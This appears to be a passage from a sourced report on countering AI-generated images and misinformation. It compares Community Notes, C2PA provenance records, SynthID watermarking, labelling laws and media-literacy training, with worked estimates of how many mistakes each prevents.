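X introduced its crowd-written notes, now called Community Notes, in 2021. A volunteer writes a short note on a post that seems misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate whether the note is helpful. X requires agreement between people who usually disagree, because a simple majority would let the larger political camp decide.

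The software estimates each person's viewpoint from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. It then models each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If a note criticises a left-wing politician, and right-wing raters like it but left-wing raters do not, the scoring model attributes the ratings to viewpoint and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both camps like the note, viewpoint cannot explain the ratings, so the score has to rise. X displays the note only if its score is high enough.

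This rule protects against one-sided notes, but it also means that most notes never appear. Chrysidis and colleagues cite earlier research in which only about 11.5% of proposed notes were published, and the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 58% of all notes.

### Delay, coverage and reposts

People engage less with a post once a note appears on it. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, reports experiments in which people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post. Later analyses of posts on X found that a note cuts reposts by roughly half after it appears. These analyses are stronger evidence than surveys of sharing intentions because they record what users did.

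Crowd-written notes often appear after most people who will see a post have already seen it. *The trust consensus paradox*, from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note, while most views and engagement come in the first few hours. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims in its sample received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

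If a post has already had 80% of its reposts when the note appears, halving the rest prevents only 10% of the total. If one false post in ten gets a note, notes prevent about 1% of reposts across all false posts. The 80% is an assumption, but the example shows how notes can work well on single posts but barely reduce the spread of falsehoods overall. An analysis that Chrysidis and colleagues cite found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced notes across the platform.

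Chrysidis and colleagues also provide the best evidence on AI images. They collected more than 150,000 image and video posts that users had written notes on, and sorted them into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned. AI-generated images were over-represented among the most popular posts by a factor of 1.56.

| | Miscaptioned images | AI-generated images | Miscaptioned videos | AI-generated videos |
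|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median hours until somebody wrote a first note | 9.4 | 11.7 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| Posts on which raters agreed about a note | 28% | 31% | 30% | 36% |

Volunteers took two hours longer to start on AI-generated items than on other items, but agreed about them slightly more often. This may be because whether a picture is synthetic is a less political question than what a genuine picture proves. The researchers also suggest that raters can point to visible errors or verification tool results. Some notes cite replies from AI assistants such as Grok, which may be no more accurate than the detectors.

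Coverage is lower than the table suggests. The hours measure only the time to the first draft of a note, which may not appear until much later. The percentages include notes that raters agreed were unhelpful, which X does not display, and the data exclude AI images that nobody wrote a note on. The researchers also could not collect posts that users had since deleted, and notes make deletion more likely, so some cases where a note worked are missing too.

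People whose posts receive a corrective note do not seem to post fewer falsehoods afterward. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in misleading posts after an account's first correction. The account's later posts did attract fewer replies, mostly in the first week.

### Meta's move from fact-checkers to notes

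In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt crowd-written notes like X's, as Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* reports. Users can now add notes to public, unpaid posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, says the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, and still uses outside parties to help find it.

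Meta asked its Oversight Board, a body that reviews the company's content decisions, which countries it should leave out if it expanded Community Notes outside the United States. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, the Board concluded that notes could improve discussion if they were numerous, fast and protected from manipulation. It warned against introducing them under repressive governments, during some elections, and during crises and conflicts. Deepfakes can do the most damage during elections and conflicts, and the hurricane figures suggest that notes are slowest during crises.

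In Poynter's *IFCN director Angie Drobnic Holan comments on Meta and Community Notes*, the head of an international network of fact-checkers compares the output of Community Notes with that of professional fact-checking. In the first six months of Meta's American notes programme, 900 notes became visible. Over a similar period in the European Union, where professional fact-checking continued, Meta used fact-checkers' work to label about 35 million Facebook posts. The comparison favours fact-checkers, because the first figure counts notes and the second counts posts, and Meta can apply one fact-check to many copies of the same claim. Still, each American note would have had to cover about 39,000 posts to match the European figure.

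## Provenance records and watermarks

Fact-checkers and note writers start work only after a picture has begun to spread. Companies that make cameras or image generators can act earlier by having their products attach information about a picture's origin as soon as they create it. That information can go into a provenance record, which travels with the file, or into a watermark, a signal hidden in the picture.

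### One photograph and its record

The leading standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which combined an Adobe initiative with a BBC and Microsoft project. Companies market the records as Content Credentials. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to write them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), *Media Integrity and Authentication*, lists later Nikon and Canon models, as well as Google's Pixel 10 phone.

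Suppose a newspaper photographer had used such a camera to photograph the undamaged Carlisle Bridge on the day of the fake picture. The camera would have written a list of statements about the photograph, such as the time and the device, and calculated a hash, a short code derived from the file's data that changes if anyone alters a pixel. The statements and the hash together form a manifest, which the camera signs with a secret key. A certificate connects that key to the camera's maker, much as a certificate connects a secure website to its owner.

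An editor at the newspaper then crops the photograph. The old hash no longer matches the file, so the editing software writes a new manifest and signs it with its own key. This manifest lists the crop, refers to the first manifest and contains a new hash. Each later edit in software that supports the standard adds another entry. An image generator follows the same procedure, except that its first manifest records that AI made the picture.

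A reader's software looks for a manifest, confirms that the signature is intact and that the signer's certificate is on a trusted list, and recalculates the hash to see whether it matches. If every check succeeds, the reader knows who signed the file, what the signer declared, and that nobody has since changed the protected data.

Young and colleagues stress that a valid provenance record does not prove that the content is true, and that trust in the record depends on trust in the signer.

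### What a missing record tells a viewer

The fake picture of the bridge had no record that anyone has reported, but neither do most genuine photographs. Suppose that a share r of genuine photographs reach viewers with a valid camera record and that no fakes do. Finding no record then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by

1 ÷ (1 − r)

If 2% of genuine photographs keep their provenance records, a viewer who gave a picture a 10% chance of being fake should raise that to 10.2% on finding no record. If 95% kept them, the viewer should raise it to 69%. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of fakery today, and would become good evidence only if nearly everyone with a camera used the standard and nearly every website preserved the records.

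Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of pictures without provenance records as the records become common. They worry about ordinary people who film human rights abuses without equipment that can create them. Genuine footage from an old phone, for example, would look suspicious.

### How records disappear

A screenshot does not keep a file's provenance record, and platforms often strip the record on upload. In September 2026, for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down the street, then looked for hidden signals in each of the 17 files they got.

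| Hidden signals | Tools |
|---|---|
| Signed C2PA record and Google's SynthID watermark | Gemini, OpenAI's tools, Runway |
| Signed C2PA record | Adobe, CapCut, Grok |
| Ordinary metadata, with no signed record | Meta AI, HappyHorse, Kling AI |
| None | Luma |

The researchers uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded copies wherever the platform allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read. TikTok added its own signed record to files it had labelled, but the other platforms mostly did not.

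A platform can read a record before discarding it and show viewers a label instead. The four platforms often failed to do this too, labelling only 36 of the 59 uploads. TikTok's published policy is to look for C2PA records, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files. X labelled nothing from Adobe or CapCut. In such cases the generator had attached a record, but viewers saw no label and anyone who saved the picture got a file without the record.

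### Records that are valid and wrong

A provenance record can also mislead even when it survives. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the C2PA standard, describes how the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, to protect users' privacy.

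The same researchers replaced the date on a signed picture, and no checking tool detected the change. They were also able to change the location on a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, because Google had put the location data in a part of the file that the hash does not cover. The standard allows this so that photographers can remove their location later. Changing the date or place is enough to pass off a picture of an old flood as a current one.

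Some provenance records expire. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed provenance checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, which is longer than this image's record lasted.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The Pixel 10 Pro and a January 2026 version of the standard include some of their suggested changes, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. Their findings show that a determined forger can succeed, but not how often anyone has tried.

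Microsoft helped to found C2PA, and Young and colleagues are nearly as cautious about cameras. A company that runs an image generator in its own data centre can guard its signing keys closely. A camera is in its owner's hands and often offline, so the owner has plenty of time to attack it. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline device can't give high-confidence results without built-in secure hardware. The standard is therefore more reliable for certifying that AI made a picture than for certifying that a picture is a photograph.

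Young and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no forgery. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph uses an AI editing tool to erase an unimportant detail, and the tool accurately records that AI altered the picture. If a platform reduces that record to a notice reading "AI", viewers may dismiss the whole photograph, which would help a politician hoping for a liar's dividend. The researchers propose showing viewers the original picture and the region that changed.

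### A watermark from generation to detection

A watermark does not depend on the file keeping its provenance record. The best documented one is Google DeepMind's SynthID, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the version for images works.

After the generator finishes the picture, a neural network called an encoder makes changes to it that are too small for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, can later score how likely a picture is to contain this signal. The decoder needs neither the original picture nor the prompt. It can also recover a short hidden message, which was 136 bits long in the version the researchers tested.

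A watermark detector needs a cut-off score for reporting a watermark, just as a viewer needs a cut-off for saying "fake". Gowal and colleagues set theirs so that the detector would falsely report a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked images, even after severe alterations. They then tested 10,000 photographs under 30 kinds of everyday change, including compression, resizing and colour adjustment.

| Changes to the image | Marked images missed by SynthID | Missed by the best rival |
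|---|---|---|
| All kinds, at random strength | 0.02% | 9.4% |
| All kinds, at full strength | 0.28% | 16.6% |
| Several at once, at full strength | 1.94% | 44.0% |

No group of people in any training trial came near these rates. But SynthID's detector has an easier task, because it looks for a signal that Google added to the image, whereas viewers have to recognise AI images of every kind.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% matters when marked images are rare. If a platform checked a million pictures and 50,000 of them carried the watermark, the detector would find nearly all of those and wrongly flag about 950 others, so 98% of its reports would be right. If only 1,000 carried it, the detector would wrongly flag about 999 others, and half of its reports would be wrong. Google can reduce these errors by letting the system give no answer when the score is unclear, or by requiring the hidden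 message to match one that Google has used.

The system's developers ran the tests on a variant that Google offers to partners, and they tested ordinary changes, not deliberate attacks. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture. A public detector makes this easier, because an attacker can alter a picture slightly, check it, and repeat until the detector finds nothing. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks require substantial resources. When they wrote, only trusted testers could use Google's verification service, but by September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues could check for SynthID through the Gemini chatbot.

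Attackers may also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look synthetic. To guard against this, Gowal and colleagues suggest that Google could store a compact description, or fingerprint, of each picture its systems make, and accept a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. The fingerprints take up storage, and the chance of a false match grows with the size of the collection.

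Neither provenance records nor watermarks help with images from generators that don't add them. SynthID's encoder is separate from the generator, so someone running an open-weight generator, which anyone can download, can skip the watermarking step. Failing to find a SynthID signal rules out only an intact picture from Google or one of its partners.

Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by late 2025. In July 2026, it was working on transparency across platforms with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI, a group that includes some of its largest rivals (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Wide adoption of watermarks by the most popular tools should catch careless fakes and honest mistakes, such as a satirical picture reposted as news.

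### Using a watermark to recover a lost record

If a platform strips a file's provenance record, a watermark can carry a reference number that leads to a stored copy of it. Young and colleagues examined which of 60 combinations of results from records, watermarks and fingerprints justify high confidence. Only 20 did, and in each of them either the record is attached and valid, or the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash exactly matches the file.

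The second condition is hard to meet because recompressing a picture or taking a screenshot of it changes its data. The watermark may survive and still lead to the right record, but the hash will no longer match. Young and colleagues would show such results only to forensic investigators, because the public might trust them too much. But a surviving watermark is good evidence that AI made the picture, and most people see compressed copies, so they would not get that evidence.

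### What people make of provenance information

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the user experiments. In it, 595 people in the United States and Britain rated posts in an imitation Twitter feed, then saw the same feed with a small provenance indicator on every post. Clicking the indicator showed who had signed the picture and how it had been edited.

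About half of the participants saw only normal-looking records. The rest also saw some posts with an "incomplete" or "invalid" record. The table shows how much each kind of record changed people's ratings of the accuracy of a post's claim.

| Record | Honest posts | Deceptive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, like every other record in the feed | +0.02 (may be chance) | −0.35 |
| Normal, beside posts with faulty records | +0.20 | −0.25 |
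| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Normal provenance records lowered belief in deceptive posts without lowering belief in honest ones, and they worked best when they revealed that somebody had combined several pictures into one. Faulty records did serious harm, because an honest post with an invalid record lost more credibility than a deceptive one. Faulty records on honest pictures are bound to be common, since platforms strip records, approved tools contradict each other, and certificates expire.

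The exact figures deserve caution because only two posts had an incomplete record and two an invalid one. Everyone also rated the feed twice, and no control group did so without the indicators. But the evidence of harm doesn't depend on comparing those two ratings, since the same honest news article scored 1.16 points lower among people who saw it with an invalid record than among those who saw it with a normal one.

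Participants rated the display's clarity 4.11 out of 5 on average, but their comments suggest it was less clear than that. One wasn't sure whether "invalid" meant that the picture had failed a check or that the check itself had gone wrong. Others asked for green and red symbols to show which pictures to trust. Feng and colleagues worry that people would read such colours as a judgement of the picture, when they would only describe its provenance record. The researchers included staff from Adobe and the BBC, two of the organisations behind the standard, so they had no obvious reason to look for confusion.

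The experiment shows little about whether people would notice the indicators in daily life. Participants saw an illustrated guide before the second round, and a couple said they would have missed the indicators without it. The experiment also measured ratings, not what people shared.

A fuller display may hold people's attention better. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, built a feed in which creators disclosed their source images, their prompts and the regions that AI had changed, and viewers could blur those regions. Fifteen viewers judged posts about the US-Iran conflict. They used the disclosures and the creators' past records of disclosure, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently make them trust what the picture showed. That is sensible, since a creator can openly disclose that a scene is invented. Because the study had so few viewers, and they knew what it was about,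 it shows how such a display can work but not how often people would use it.

Creators have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. One who makes financial content told LeeYouk they feared viewers would scroll past any post with an AI label, even if AI had only extended the background. LeeYouk also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI.

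None of these studies tested how people judge a genuine picture without a record when other pictures in the feed have one. Feng and colleagues gave every post a record. The closest evidence comes from Pawelczyk and colleagues' German experiment, in which AI labels on some posts made unlabelled photographs slightly more believable. Camera records could easily have the opposite effect, because they mark genuine pictures and leave people to doubt the rest.

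### Laws that require marking

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI, to mark what their systems produce in a form that software can detect. Deployers, those who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's official guide, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

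The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026 as a voluntary way to show compliance. It asks providers for two layers of marking, signed metadata and a hidden watermark, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. In the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, Meta AI's picture carried only ordinary metadata, though Meta still had more than two months of the transition period left.

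The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, set out what the duties cover. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that the guidelines treat a realistic scene as a deepfake if it could plausibly exist, whether or not its maker meant to deceive. An image of a dragon usually falls outside the definition, as do crops and colour corrections.

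The Act does not cover people who use AI in a purely personal capacity. If a private individual in the EU now posted a fake picture of a broken bridge, the generator's provider would have had to mark it, but the person posting it would not have to disclose anything under the Act. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one measure the largest platforms can take against serious risks, but does not require it.

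China's rules go further. Companies and individuals may not remove the compulsory labels, and China's regulation of "deep synthesis" services also requires providers to keep logs and let users add prominent labels of their own. South Korea has required providers to tell users about realistic AI-generated content since January 2026.

California's AI Transparency Act covers every stage from the generator to the viewer. Young and colleagues describe its timetable as of January 2026, when legislators were still amending it.

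| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Add a hidden disclosure to all output, offer users a visible one, and publish a free detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it where feasible, and show it to users |
| January 2027 | Sites that host AI systems | Stop knowingly offering generators that add no lasting disclosure |
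| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Give users the option of adding provenance data |

The duty on platforms addresses the stripping that Rijsbosch and colleagues found. The duty on hosting sites is the only one here aimed at open-weight generators that leave out the mark, but it can't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

The Act also calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Young and colleagues reply that nobody can yet make a disclosure that a skilled attacker cannot remove. They also object that platforms may display ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit, beside signed records. Microsoft has an interest in the standard it helped create, but the objection still holds, because a viewer would see a forged date and a signed one in the same place.

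Text is the hardest medium to mark. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text written by its Claude models under new European requirements. But according to Young and colleagues, every method of watermarking text is vulnerable to paraphrasing, and detection is less reliable for short passages, such as most posts and messages.

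## Training, labels and provenance compared on one scale

Researchers have measured lessons in standard deviations, labels in rating points and watermarks in detection rates, so their results are hard to compare directly. Counting mistakes gives a rough common scale. Over a month,

mistakes prevented = fake items met × share of people or items reached × share who attend × fall in error for those who do × share of that effect remaining

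The measure may also make people doubt genuine items, and those new mistakes have to be subtracted.

If 1,000 people each see 200 items a month, ten of them fake, together they see 10,000 fakes and 190,000 genuine items. These numbers are assumed, though the 5% prevalence matches the earlier worked example. If these people missed fakes as often as the untrained people in the first trial by Geissler and colleagues, they would accept about 3,900 of the fakes.

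| | Video campaign | School course | AI label | Provenance display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 50% of people (assumed) | 10% of people (assumed) | 33% of fakes | 10% of fakes (assumed) |
| Attend | 18% | 80% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) |
| Fall in error on fakes | 4 points | 13 points (assumed) | 9 points | 9 points (assumed) |
| Effect remaining | 50% (assumed) | 80% | 100% | 100% |
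| **Mistakes prevented** | 18 | 83 | 149 | 9 |
| Genuine items affected | All that viewers meet | All that students meet | 0.5% wrongly labelled (assumed) | 1% with an incomplete record (assumed) |
| Rise in error on those | 2 points | 4 points (assumed) | 9 points | 12 points (assumed) |
| **New mistakes** | 171 | 486 | 43 | 23 |
| **Net** | −153 | −403 | +106 | −14 |

The 18% comes from the YouTube campaign. The error rates for video come from *Critical thinking and misinformation vulnerability*, an experiment in Colombia in which people who saw a video were 4 percentage points less likely to find a fake headline reliable. They were also 2 points less likely to trust a true one, though that difference may be due to chance. The school trials reported effects in standard deviations and tested no synthetic media, so the error rates in that column come from Geissler and colleagues' illustrated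 tips, and only the estimate of how long the effect lasts comes from the Bihar trial.

The label's coverage is Indicator's October 2025 figure, and its effect is the 0.09 reported by Pawelczyk and colleagues, read as nine points. The 10% for provenance may be too high, because platforms often strip the records. The provenance display's effect on fakes is set equal to the label's. Its harm is a third larger because, in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, an incomplete record hurt honest posts about 1.3 times as much as a normal record hurt deceptive ones.

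### Which input decides each result

If each measure reached everybody, held their attention and had an effect that never faded, a video would prevent 400 mistakes, a course 1,300, and a label or a display 900 each. The table's figures are 1% to 17% of those maximums, and most of the shortfall comes from delivery.

The video's largest measured loss comes from people who are shown it but don't watch. If they all watched, it would prevent 100 mistakes instead of 18. Forgetting could matter even more, since Capewell and colleagues found almost no effect left after 48 hours among people who took no immediate test. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) notes that literacy lessons and prebunking need users' willing participation, while a brief accuracy prompt requires much less of them.

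The course is limited mainly by how few people take it in any month. A one-month count also understates its benefit, because the Bihar gains were still present four months later and parents had gained too.

The label's effect depends mainly on coverage. It would prevent 63 mistakes at Instagram's 14% coverage and about 300 at LinkedIn's 67%. If labels also make unlabelled fakes slightly more believable, as the German experiment hinted, about a quarter of the 149 prevented mistakes would no longer be prevented. The provenance display would prevent very few mistakes, because few fakes keep a provenance record and few viewers would open one.

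The net figures for training depend almost entirely on how much it raises false alarms, which has been poorly measured. Genuine items outnumber fakes by 19 to one here, so a lesson that cuts misses by 13 points reduces total mistakes only if it raises false alarms by less than 0.7 points. No trial described so far was large enough to detect a rise that small. If false alarms rise by only 0.2 points, as in the repeat trial by Geissler and colleagues, the course would prevent 81 mistakes and cause 24, which changes its result from a large loss to a modest gain.

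The subtraction probably also understates the net benefit of training. Participants in a trial have to judge every image, whereas people scrolling never question most pictures. If they apply a lesson only to items that already look doubtful, a larger share of those items will be fake and the net benefit will be greater. The label looks better partly because most genuine items don't carry it, but that advantage would vanish if platforms wrongly labelled more than about 1.7% of genuine items, a rate the audits did not measure.

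### Several measures in one trial

Trials that test several measures on similar people avoid having to borrow numbers from separate studies. One of the largest, *Combating misinformation*, tested nine measures, including accuracy prompts, literacy tips, inoculation and debunking, on 33,233 Americans, using true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. Many of the measures improved discernment, both in judging accuracy and in deciding what to share. That counts against the idea that only one method works, but participants read the headlines during a survey, where they were almost certain to pay attention.

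Results for sharing intentions are more mixed. *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Africa* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023) tested 40 combinations of measures on Facebook Messenger users in Kenya and Nigeria. Warning flags on posts had no effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a sizeable one. Literacy tips and an accuracy prompt helped.

*The Misleading count* suggests that the design of a flag matters. Its three experiments showed how many users had marked a post "misleading" beside its like count. This "misleading" count reduced people's willingness to share misinformation by 0.20 standard deviations. A high count was more effective than an accuracy prompt in one experiment, but less effective than Twitter's official "misleading" tag in another. The tag also prevented users from sharing the post, so it did more than inform them.

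The best comparison on AI-written falsehoods comes from Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They sorted 214,646 fact-checked claims by persuasion strategy, such as borrowed authority or appeals to fear. They then randomly assigned 749 Americans to one of five conditions: no briefing, an accuracy prompt, a lesson on the strategies, a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false, or both the lesson and the reminder. Everyone rated seven true claims and 13 false ones written by GPT-4o.

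The combined briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, and the accuracy prompt widened it by 0.12. Either gain could be due to chance. The combined briefing's gain was 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. Guo and colleagues have good evidence that their briefing did not make people cynical, because average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. Their evidence that it helped is weaker, because their main test, the overall result, failed.

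Ranking the methods across separate studies is even harder. In their June 2025 slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay describe pooling raw data from many trials and conclude that it is not yet clear which interventions work best, or whether they mostly make people more suspicious.

### Paying people to be right

In the network meta-analysis described earlier, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, paying people for correct answers produced one of the clearer gains in discernment, though it involves no teaching. It raised d′ by 0.20 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.31) without making people more inclined to say "false". Media-literacy training raised d′ by 0.08, which could be chance, and inoculation raised it by 0.002.

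A gain of 0.20 would raise a typical person's accuracy from about 69% to 73%. Illustrated tips produced a gain of about this size in Geissler and colleagues' first trial, though on different material. Paying people doesn't show them which headlines are false, so those who were paid must have had some ability they were not using. Accuracy therefore depends on effort as well as skill. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, with 34,286 participants, fits this explanation, because in every country people who cared more about accuracy were better at telling true claims from false ones.

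Payment may also change what people are willing to admit. A supporter who suspects that a flattering story about their party is false may still call it true when no money depends on the answer. The payment result comes from 1,246 people, and the analysis had the problems with discarded ratings described earlier, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

In *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), Qian, Shen and colleagues tested rewards for checking pictures. They taught people to run a reverse image search, then showed them four posts on an imitation social network, half of which paired real photographs with misleading captions. Some people earned money or a profile badge for doing the search, and others earned one of these rewards for judging the post correctly. One comparison group had the lesson without rewards, and another had no lesson.

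Paying people to search was the only incentive that improved discernment immediately, by 0.3 points on a scale from −4 to 4. A week later, with no rewards, the groups that had been rewarded for correct answers did best, by about a quarter of a point. Qian and colleagues conclude that rewarding results builds lasting skill. But those groups had been told immediately whether each answer was right, and four of the six posts in the second test were repeated from the first, so they may just have remembered the answers.

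Platforms are unlikely to pay users for each correct judgement, so a course that improves people's skill without giving them a reason to use it will lose most of its value outside the classroom.

### People and detectors together

In early 2025 an American judge asked a team at Northwestern University for a deepfake of the judge chopping wood. Automated detectors did not recognise it as fake, which led to a larger test. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on a standard collection of deepfakes and on new videos that volunteers had filmed at home. Half the videos in each set were fake.

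| Average accuracy | Standard collection | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74% | 78% |
| One detector | 61% | 54% |
| Several people's ratings combined | 89% | 93% |
| All detectors combined | 87% | 61% |
| People and detectors combined | 94% | 92% |

Each video got about six human ratings on average, and the researchers weighted each rating by the rater's accuracy on other videos. Combining the ratings added about 15 points, more than the illustrated tips added to anyone's detection of fakes.

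Adding detectors helped on the standard collection but not on the home videos. It did remove the worst errors, where the combined verdict was confidently wrong. People's worst errors mostly came from taking fakes for real, while the detectors' came from calling genuine videos fake. This difference is based on very few videos, as the detectors made only eight such errors across both sets. Averaging two verdicts also makes an extreme answer less likely, whoever gives them. The fakes were mostly face swaps, so the detectors might do better or worse on scenes from current generators.

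*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) lists an earlier experiment by Boyd and colleagues in which practice with feedback and help from AI raised people's detection of synthetic faces from 51.9% to 65.2%. Those figures cover only fakes, so some of the gain may come from people becoming more suspicious of all faces.

A newsroom or moderation team can ask several people and run a detector before judging a clip, which a person scrolling alone cannot easily do. Moderators also tend to see posts that somebody has already reported, so a higher share will be fake and a few extra false alarms will do less harm. Their decisions affect everyone who later sees the post. By the table's figures, raising label coverage by ten percentage points would prevent 45 more mistakes a month, more than twice as many as the video campaign prevents.

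That favours spending on moderators and journalists first, though the training should go mainly to newcomers. In Kamali and colleagues' study, analysts with over a year of forensic experience gained only about two points from a half-hour lesson. Experienced staff may gain more from a routine for getting second opinions.

Guo and colleagues also gave their briefing to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and asked it to judge claims about events after its training data ended. The chance that it rated a true claim above a false one rose from 68% to 81%. For people given the same briefing, it rose from 76% to 80%. A screening model receives the whole lesson every time and retains all of it, so two of the formula's largest losses disappear. But another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse at the task when given the strategies without the reminder that persuasion isn't proof of falsehood.

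### Teaching people to read a provenance record

Training and provenance displays could complement each other, because the displays supply evidence that people can't see in the media itself, and training could teach them to look for it. No trial seems to have tested this. Feng and colleagues gave every participant the same guide to the display, so their results don't show how much the guide helped. They point out that Twitter and Facebook introduced their own warning labels without a tutorial.

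A lesson would have to teach people not to misread provenance records. A record is "incomplete" if somebody edited the picture in software that doesn't support the standard, as honest people often do, and "invalid" if it fails its checks. A valid record doesn't show that a picture is true, and Golaszewski and colleagues note that some of the standard's promoters have overstated what it can do.

By the formula, if a lesson raised the share of people who look at provenance displays from 10% to 50%, the display would prevent 45 mistakes instead of 9. It would also cause 114 mistakes instead of 23, unless the lesson persuaded people not to treat an incomplete record as a sign of fakery. A useful trial would therefore compare a display alone, a lesson alone and both together, and would include honest pictures, some with broken records and some with no record. Young and colleagues call for research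 on how people respond to such mixed feeds, and say the findings should shape media-literacy teaching.
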